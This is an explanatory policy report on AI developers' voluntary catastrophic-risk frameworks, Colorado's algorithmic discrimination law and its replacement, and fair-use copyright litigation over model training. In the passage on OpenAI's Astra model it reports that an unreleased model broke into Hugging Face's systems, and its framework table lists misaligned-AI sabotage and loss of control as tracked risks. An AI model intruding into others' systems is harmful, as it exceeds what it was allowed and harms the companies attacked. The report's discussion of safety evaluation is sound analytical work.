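# Why AI developers volunteered catastrophic-risk frameworks while contesting liability for present harms

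## What the frameworks promise and what present-harm liability demands

A catastrophic-risk framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing such policies in September 2023, when no law required them to. Over the same years, these companies, or trade groups acting for them, resisted present-harm liability, which is legal responsibility for harms that people said had already happened. The alleged harms included discrimination by automated systems, the copying of books and journalism to train models, and injuries to chatbot users.

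OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, volunteered a catastrophic-risk framework and contested liability for copyright infringement within three weeks. On 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". On 27 December, The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in a federal court in New York for copying millions of its articles to train models. OpenAI said publicly on 8 January 2024 that the suit had no merit and that training on publicly available internet material was fair use, which under US copyright law permits some copying without permission or payment.

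The two positions need not conflict, since a company can think a lawsuit is mistaken and still want to prevent a pandemic. But other developers have also taken both positions, and to understand why, it helps to know first what a framework commits a company to and what a court could make it do.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, promises that take effect only when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to give real help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, describes its procedures in enough detail to follow one biological threshold from beginning to end.

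OpenAI tracks a capability only if it passes five tests. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to a harm, and some way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. And its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas pass all five tests: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

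OpenAI sets thresholds for each area. A model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not reach the threshold. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

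OpenAI's testers then try to get the most out of the model, as an attacker would, by using a variant that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. They begin with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. The biological tests cover the stages from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. OpenAI treats any one set of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out after a model is finished. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, receives the results in a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

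If a model reaches the High biological level, OpenAI must protect it against theft and must have defences against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use for signs of weapons work, or give access only to people it trusts. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could still happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains.

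In the final step, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Nobody outside the company and its board has a vote at any step. The decision comes earlier for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

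The procedure had its hardest trial so far in the summer of 2026, over cyberattack rather than biology. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work after two events: it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had stopped certain training for two weeks and delayed a larger run until 28 August. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6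 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

So a threshold can coincide with a real delay to a company's most capable model. It is less clear how much of the delay the framework caused, because the break-in at Hugging Face was reason enough to pause and review security, and OpenAI judged its own safeguards.

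### Who published what, and when

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the concept to 2023 and the first policy to September of that year. That policy was the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic's version history (2026) dates it to 19 September. OpenAI published the first version of its own framework three months later. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom.

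Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. The original signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. There was no penalty for breaking this promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a draft.

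The order in which companies published their frameworks matters for any account of their motives. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before governments had collected signed commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had already promised governments that they would publish frameworks by a deadline, so their publication was less voluntary.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies and compared them on nine elements. All twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. Eleven covered protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and nine said when or how often the company would test. Eight gave conditions for halting development; Amazon and xAI were among the four that did not. Only seven committed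 the company to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. METR recorded whether each policy included an element, not how firmly it bound the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best score was 34 percent.

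Several of the texts have changed since. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the latest on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic keeps its thresholds in that version but separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its April 2025 version, but it later applied that version's thresholds to Astra and had apparently published no replacement by October. For the other five developers, the texts below come from METR's December 2025 list, and later versions may exist. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

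| Developer | First framework | Text | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research, above all in AI |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
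| Meta | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

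### Which harms fall outside

That last column consists almost entirely of weapons, cyberattack, AI systems that escape or undermine human control, and AI that speeds up its own development. It does not include bias, copyright infringement or emotional harm to users. Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation comes closest to psychological injury, but its thresholds concern severe harm.

The developers have mostly drawn this line on purpose. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), catastrophic risk means the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's severity threshold has a similar effect. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, from its framework because it judged that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It now addresses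 persuasion elsewhere.

Each of the three disputed harms fails at least one of OpenAI's five tests, although OpenAI does not itself apply the tests to them. A biased hiring tool causes no net new harm, at least in kind, because employers discriminated long before 2021. A publisher whose articles a developer has copied can be compensated with money, so the harm is remediable. A user's death after long conversations with a chatbot is irremediable, but it is one death, and the threshold for severe harm is thousands. It is unclear from the text whether many such deaths, spread over years, would count as one severe harm.

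The exclusions follow from the criteria, but the companies chose the criteria. A framework can cover bias, and some companies' frameworks do. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at-scale", according to METR.

The large developers also have policies on present harms. Anthropic says it addresses concerns other than catastrophe through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI bars the use of its products to manipulate political views, and in its framework it mentions continuing studies of emotional well-being and bias. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) gave youth safety and deepfakes their own headings, separate from frontier model safety. But a usage policy mostly limits what customers may do with a model,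 while a framework limits when the developer may release one.

### What a claimant can demand

Neither sort of policy gives an injured person a right to payment. That requires a legal claim, which concerns harm that has already occurred, whereas a framework is meant to prevent harm. A claim needs a claimant who suffered the injury, a defendant whom the law holds responsible for it, and a court with power to decide the case. If the claimant wins, the court usually awards damages, a sum of money meant to make good the loss, and sometimes also orders the defendant to stop the conduct. In the New York Times case, the newspaper alleges copying without a licence, and in its complaint it put the damages in the billions of dollars.

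A developer that runs its own framework decides what counts as dangerous, which tests to use and how much to publish, but it loses most of that control in court. A single harmed person can sue, whatever the scale of the harm. A judge or jury applies rules that the company did not write, and in a US civil case the claimant normally has to show only that the facts alleged are more likely true than not. Before trial, the claimant can usually obtain internal documents and question employees under oath.

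Three kinds of legal obligation are easy to run together here.

- A statutory duty is something a legislature orders a company to do, such as testing a system for bias or publishing a safety policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
- A regulator's penalty is a fine that public officials seek when a company breaks such a duty, and the money normally goes to the state.
- A private lawsuit is a claim by the injured person, who keeps the award.

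A private lawsuit can rest on law developed by judges or on a statute. Judges developed much of product liability law, which requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by defective products or missing warnings. A statute supports a private lawsuit only if it contains a private right of action, a provision that lets injured people sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Much of the lobbying over AI bills concerns this provision.

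California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, imposes the first two kinds of obligation but not the third. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that these developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine, and none of it goes to people hurt by a model. Under federal copyright law, by contrast, owners sue for themselves. If they registered their works in time, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work the defendant wilfully infringed, without proof of actual loss. At that rate, damages for seven works exceed the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and the disputes over AI training involve millions of works.

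SB 53 also means that a developer's catastrophic-risk policy is no longer entirely voluntary. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models too, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. SB 53's threshold is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, which is far lower than OpenAI's threshold but still far above one injured user.

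Lawsuits have a weakness too, which is that they deter developers less when the damages would exceed what the developers could pay. No developer could pay the full damages from an engineered pandemic, so it would be what lawyers call judgment-proof. This makes a respectable case for addressing catastrophic risks through rules that apply beforehand, whatever the developers' motives for writing theirs. But it does not explain why the same companies fight claims over harms of an ordinary size, which courts handle every day.

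Five explanations are on offer, and more than one may be true of the same company.

- Sincere belief: the people who run these companies think an AI catastrophe likely enough to need special precautions, and think the claims about present harm weaker or legally mistaken.
- Low cost: a promise about an ability that no model yet has costs little to make, while a lost lawsuit costs money straight away.
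- Forestalling regulation: developers adopt voluntary rules so that lawmakers will pass no binding ones, or weaker ones.
- Reputation: a published framework makes a company look responsible to customers, investors and officials, whether or not its conduct bears that out.
- Staff pressure: researchers who fear catastrophe, and whom their employers would struggle to replace, push for frameworks, while nobody with similar leverage inside the companies pushes for paying claimants.

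## How industry contested algorithmic discrimination laws

The fight over algorithmic discrimination took place largely in state legislatures, while disputes over copying and chatbot injuries went mostly to the courts. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful unequal treatment or effect caused by an automated system, such as when hiring software marks down older applicants. In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US law against it, SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act. Two years later, before the act had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a much narrower one.

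State records only partly support attributing that outcome to the companies that wrote catastrophic-risk frameworks. Four frontier developers lobbied to amend the act and a fifth sued to block it. None registered as an opponent, and much of the resistance came from hospitals, insurers, banks and chambers of commerce.

### What the act asked of developers and users

The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers, the organisations that use a system, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

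According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), Colorado's AI law would have required a hospital using software to sort job applications to have a written risk management policy and an impact assessment. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, known limits, foreseeable risks of discrimination and monitoring plans. The hospital would also have had to notify applicants beforehand, explain how it reached a decision, and let them correct wrong data.

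The developer mostly had to disclose information. It had to give the hospital documentation of foreseeable discrimination risks and a summary of how it governed its data, and tell the public how it managed those risks. If it learned that the system had discriminated, or was reasonably likely to, it had to inform the state's attorney general.

Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The act created no private right of action, although a rejected applicant could still have sued under older civil rights law. Industry was therefore resisting statutory duties and a regulator's penalties, not a new kind of private lawsuit.

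The duties were familiar to developers, whose own frameworks rely on similar steps. The software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, had published a guide to impact assessments for AI bias, but it still asked for changes to the bill.

### Who lobbied in 2024

Colorado lobbyists register each client's position on a bill as supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring. The register for SB 24-205, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists about 90 clients. Google and Microsoft were registered as amending. Amazon and Meta each had some lobbyists registered as amending and others as monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not listed.

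Outright opponents of the act included the US Chamber of Commerce, several local chambers and the Consumer Technology Association. The Computer & Communications Industry Association registered its opposition on 24 May, a week after the governor signed the act. TechNet, which says it represents over 90 technology companies (*AI Impact Task Force Presentation*, 2024), registered its position as "amending".

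Most of the other names belong to organisations that would use AI or sell services to those that do. At least a dozen insurers and insurance associations registered, as did hospitals, banks and airlines. AdventHealth, a hospital chain, had seven entries to Google's four. Bankers, insurers and hospitals asked for amendments at a House hearing on 4 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024).

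Unions also opposed the bill at that hearing, including the Colorado AFL-CIO and the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents Google employees, though probably not for the chambers' reasons. The AFL-CIO testified the following year for a bill with stricter liability. *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026), from the Colorado public radio station KUNC, reports that consumer advocates thought the law too weak.

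In the register, "amending" can mean anything from correcting a definition to removing the central duty. The trade groups' aims are better documented. In December 2024 the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce jointly submitted *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), which proposed redefining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. No comparable document sets out what Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta individually asked for, and a trade group's position does not prove that every member shared it.

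### The special session of August 2025

Governor Jared Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed the act with stated reservations. Weeks later, he joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, in a letter promising revisions. A 26-member task force then spent the second half of 2024 on the problem and found more disagreement than agreement, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025).

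In the spring of 2025, Rodriguez introduced a bill to fix the act. The Colorado Technology Association testified against the bill, while TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, testified (2025) that the act was "problematic" and that lawmakers should delay it by a year if they could not fix it. Rodriguez himself moved to shelve the bill.

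Polis then put the act on the agenda of a special session that opened on 21 August 2025, called mainly to close a state budget shortfall. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill, according to Axios Denver's count of state records, quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Some of these organisations were outside the technology industry. The early registrations in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and the AFL-CIO, both supporting the bill, as well as United Airlines and the state's mortgage lenders. *The big winner of the special session*, a newspaper column by Bzdek (2025), therefore overstates the industry's share by attributing all 150 lobbyists to it.

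Legislators had four bills before them:

- Rodriguez's "AI Sunshine Act" (SB 25B-004) would have simplified the duties but made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so that either might have to pay in full for a violation.
- A rival bill from moderate Democrats (HB 25B-1008) would have let the attorney general sue under existing consumer protection law while limiting individual lawsuits. Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, identifies it as the one industry backed.
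- A Republican bill (HB 25B-1009) would have confined the act to employment and public safety.
- Another Republican bill (SB 25B-008) would have repealed the act and barred discrimination by any technology.

By Sunday, 24 August, leading Democrats thought they had the framework of a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that deployers list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision. But during the Senate debate he removed the liability shields that would have protected companies in some circumstances, and by Monday morning the agreement was collapsing. He offered to withdraw the liability provision altogether, but it was too late to save the deal. The legislature instead delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and changed nothing else. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original act, said of the technology companies,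 "They didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make."

It is hard to establish which companies Titone had in mind. The table shows the positions that each developer's own lobbyists registered. The 2025 column comes from a list made in the first days of the session, so it may omit later entries.

| Developer | SB 24-205, 2024 | SB 25B-004, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Amending | No entry |
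| Microsoft | Amending | Amending |
| Amazon | Amending; monitoring | Monitoring |
| Meta | Amending; monitoring | No entry |
| OpenAI | No entry | No entry |
| Anthropic | No entry | No entry |
| xAI | No entry | No entry |

At the Colorado Senate hearing on 21 August 2025, the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for amendments, and NetChoice, another technology trade group, opposed the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). No frontier developer spoke under its own name there, or at the hearings of May 2024, May 2025 and May 2026 on the act and the bills to revise it.

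These lists therefore record no position on the act from OpenAI or Anthropic. That doesn't show that either company supported it, and either could have worked through a trade group. OpenAI did take a public position on a different Colorado bill, on children and chatbots. *As the AI age evolves, Colorado must step up* (2026), a guest column in Colorado Politics, describes amendments the company had proposed to strengthen that bill.

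### xAI's lawsuit

xAI was the only frontier developer to attack the act openly. On 9 April 2026 it sued Weiser to prevent enforcement, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) rests on four constitutional claims.

The free-speech claim centres on an exception in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which left out uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado was favouring one side of a political controversy, and that it could comply only by changing what its model, Grok, says on such subjects, which would be compelled speech that the First Amendment forbids. xAI also argues that the act was too vague because it did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination", and left Weiser to decide their meaning through his own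 rules, which invited arbitrary enforcement. The company further claims that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders and denying equal protection of the laws.

The speech argument fits a chatbot's answer about racial justice better than it fits a score that ranks job applicants. The act applied when a system's output influenced a consequential decision, and its definition of discrimination covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. xAI named résumé screening and mortgage processing among Grok's uses to show that the act covered it. The vagueness argument was harder to dismiss, because the act left so much to later rules. xAI could also quote the defendant, who had called the act "really problematic" the previous August.

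On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It objected to the act's treatment of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the government's reasoning that developers would have to use characteristics such as race and sex when building their models to prevent unequal outcomes, and that the state was therefore forcing them to discriminate. The department also objected to the exception for diversity. The disparate-impact argument depends on whether checking a model's results by race, and then choosing a design with less skewed results, amounts to treating people differently because of race. If it does, the argument threatens much more than Colorado's act, because US employers have faced disparate-impact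 claims since a 1971 Supreme Court decision.

No court ruled on these issues before the legislature acted. Weiser agreed in April to suspend enforcement, and the resulting stay was based on the likelihood of a new law, not on the merits. In October 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing.

### What the replacement removed and kept

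The lawsuit accounts for little of the new law's content, because a working group had settled most of the text before xAI sued. Polis convened the group, which included no legislators or lobbyists, in October 2025. It met behind closed doors and published a unanimous draft the following March. Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reports that the eventual bill, SB 26-189, was nearly identical to the draft except for tighter limits on a company's chance to correct a violation before facing enforcement. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027.

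The new law removed the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments, the risk management policies and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Deployers must still notify people before using automated technology in a consequential decision. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the technology's role, allow corrections to personal data and offer human review. Developers must still document intended uses, limitations and categories of training data. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, the maximum penalty is unchanged, and individuals still have no right to sue under the law.

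On discrimination itself, the legislature relied on existing state law, roughly as the three trade groups had asked in December 2024. It divided liability between developers and deployers according to fault, and protected developers when a deployer uses a system in an unintended way. It also voided contracts that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use, which protects deployers with little bargaining power. According to the news site ArcaMax, the March draft did not cover large language models such as ChatGPT, which it treated as consumer tools.

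Rodriguez sponsored the new bill without enthusiasm. He told Axios that it struck "an appropriate balance" (*Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*), but days later he told a Senate committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He blamed this on technology companies' money and a change of direction in Washington. Still, the bill had broad support. The Colorado Technology Association, the state hospital association and the ACLU of Colorado all testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Consumer Reports and several labour representatives wanted amendments.

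### The objections and the replies

Many critics thought the act too vague to obey. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers would struggle to define artificial intelligence without regulating all consumer software, and that they should have regulated harm instead of a technology. The Colorado Technology Association's support for the replacement somewhat weakens this objection. The replacement applies to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, which Arnold & Porter considers a broader range than the act covered. The association seems to have cared more about the duties attached to the definition than about the definition itself.

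Complaints about compliance costs came mainly from users of AI. Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025) reports that the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora warned of lost jobs and millions of dollars in implementation expenses. Virginia's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing that state's AI bill in March 2025, calling it "burdensome" to the industry. Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, replies that business groups have for years used warnings about stifled innovation to block AI laws of every kind. She also notes that the Sunshine Act would have reduced the obligations of Colorado's businesses and agencies. It still failed over developer liability, so the cost to users cannot have been the only objection.

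Developers argue more convincingly that they do not control how customers use a general-purpose model. A company that sells access to a chatbot may never learn that a landlord is using it to rank tenants, though the landlord, as the deployer, cannot inspect the training data. The act partly accounted for developers' limited knowledge by restricting the duty of care to known or reasonably foreseeable risks. Joint liability would not have accounted for it, at least after Rodriguez removed the shields. Dividing liability by fault addresses the developers' objection more directly than abolishing the duty of care.

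Opponents also pointed out that discrimination is already illegal, whatever tool an employer uses. But a person who does not know that software rejected her has little reason to invoke the law, which is why the Sunshine Act's supporters emphasized disclosure. The new law keeps the disclosure requirement but drops impact assessments. Without them, a pattern across thousands of applicants may go unnoticed, because each applicant sees only her own rejection. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), objects to the loss of the assessments and to the fact that individuals cannot enforce the law themselves.

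In 2026, Connecticut's legislature strengthened existing civil rights law. Employers there cannot defend against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system. If an employer tested the system for bias beforehand, courts may consider that in its favour, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to.

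## Why developers defend training on copyrighted work as fair use

In Colorado, most frontier developers asked for amendments or let trade groups speak for them, but on copyright they have argued in their own names. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each told a federal judge that copying copyrighted works to train a model is fair use and that they owe the owners nothing for it. Anthropic has also agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for how it obtained their books, not for training on them.

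### What a loss would cost

A developer copies works at the start of production. Judge William Alsup described the steps in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's engineers copied each chosen book from a central library into a training set. They removed headers and page numbers, then converted the text into sequences of numbers, which they copied repeatedly during training. The authors who sued argued that the finished model also holds a compressed copy of each book, and Alsup accepted this for the purposes of the ruling.

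If the copies made for training infringe copyright, the problem affects every model a developer sells, including harmless ones. The developer cannot cleanly remove one publisher's articles from a finished model, so obeying an order to stop using them might mean retraining the model from scratch.

The damages could also be enormous. US law sets a minimum, normally $750 per work, and a maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Publishers suing OpenAI in New York assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If all of them qualified, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion and the maximum about $1.6 trillion. OpenAI's exposure is probably much lower, because some owners may have registered their works too late, and the parties can dispute whether an article or a whole newspaper issue counts as one work.

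### The four factors

Under the Copyright Act, a court deciding whether a use is fair weighs four factors together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copied work;
- how much of the work the defendant copied;
- the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value.

When courts consider the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new instead of replacing the original. Developers say that a novelist writes to entertain readers, while developers copy the novel so that a model can learn statistical patterns in language. The Justice Department sided with developers in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York Times case. Copyright owners answer that both uses are commercial and that a chatbot can serve the same readers.

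The nature of the work matters less, though it helps novelists more than newspapers because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing. The amount copied seems to weigh against developers, who copy whole works. But a federal appeals court in New York approved Google's book search in 2015 after considering how much of each book the public could see, rather than how much Google had scanned.

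Most of the dispute is about market effect. If a model reproduces an author's text, courts readily count that as harm. Judges disagree about whether two other possible harms count. Authors might lose the fees that developers would otherwise pay for training licences, and a model's output might compete with their books without copying a sentence from them, which is known as market dilution.

A court can also treat collecting works, training on them and producing answers as separate uses, and reach a different result for each. In Anthropic's case, a judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over those copies.

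### Bartz and the price of piracy

Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to take them from pirate sites, to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from another site in July 2022. The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept them.

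In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He emailed major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, after the last of these pirate downloads and before the first of these purchases. The timing shows that the company's caution about future models did not extend to how it was acquiring books, though it does not show that the company was insincere about catastrophic risk.

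Judge Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training was fair use. Scanning the books Anthropic had purchased was also fair use, because the company had merely replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not passed it on. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, so he did not have to rule on that question.

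The parties then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The number of books covered is far below seven million partly because the class included only those with timely copyright registration.

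The payment per book is about four times the usual statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed more than $72 billion, while Alsup put its annual revenue at just over $1 billion. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle, whatever it thought of its chances on appeal.

The settlement did not set a price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer may buy one used copy of a book and train on it, and the author earns nothing from that sale.

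### Kadrey and the flooded market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Meta had tried to license books, but gave up because of logistical problems and downloaded them from pirate libraries, according to Midpage's summary of the case.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, and found that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter. He also held that authors are "not entitled to the market for licensing their works as AI training data" (quoted in Meeker, 2025, *Meta Wins Partial Summary Judgment in AI Infringement Claim*). A court could count licensing fees as lost only by assuming that developers owed them, which is the point in dispute.

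But Chhabria thought market dilution could defeat fair use in most such cases. A model trained on novels can produce endless competing novels, which might not hurt famous writers but could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*). The authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, but he wrote that plaintiffs with better evidence "will often win". Chhabria also rejected Meta's claim that making developers pay would harm the public interest, according to the US Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

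Alsup reasoned that copyright law has always allowed people to learn from books and then write new works that compete with them. The judges also differed over piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use, while Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for.

The Justice Department argues that Chhabria's dilution theory conflates training, which shows the public nothing, with outputs, which usually resemble no particular book. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department says that under Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway's estate for every book she later published. The comparison is sound in principle but weaker on scale, because Didion could not write nearly as fast as a model. Judges will side with the department if they think copyright guards only against substitutes that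 borrow protected text, but may side with Chhabria if they think it protects the incentive to write.

### The law in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, upholding a judgment for Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, against the start-up Ross Intelligence. A contractor for Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 training memos. The lower court had found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 headnotes were closely copied.

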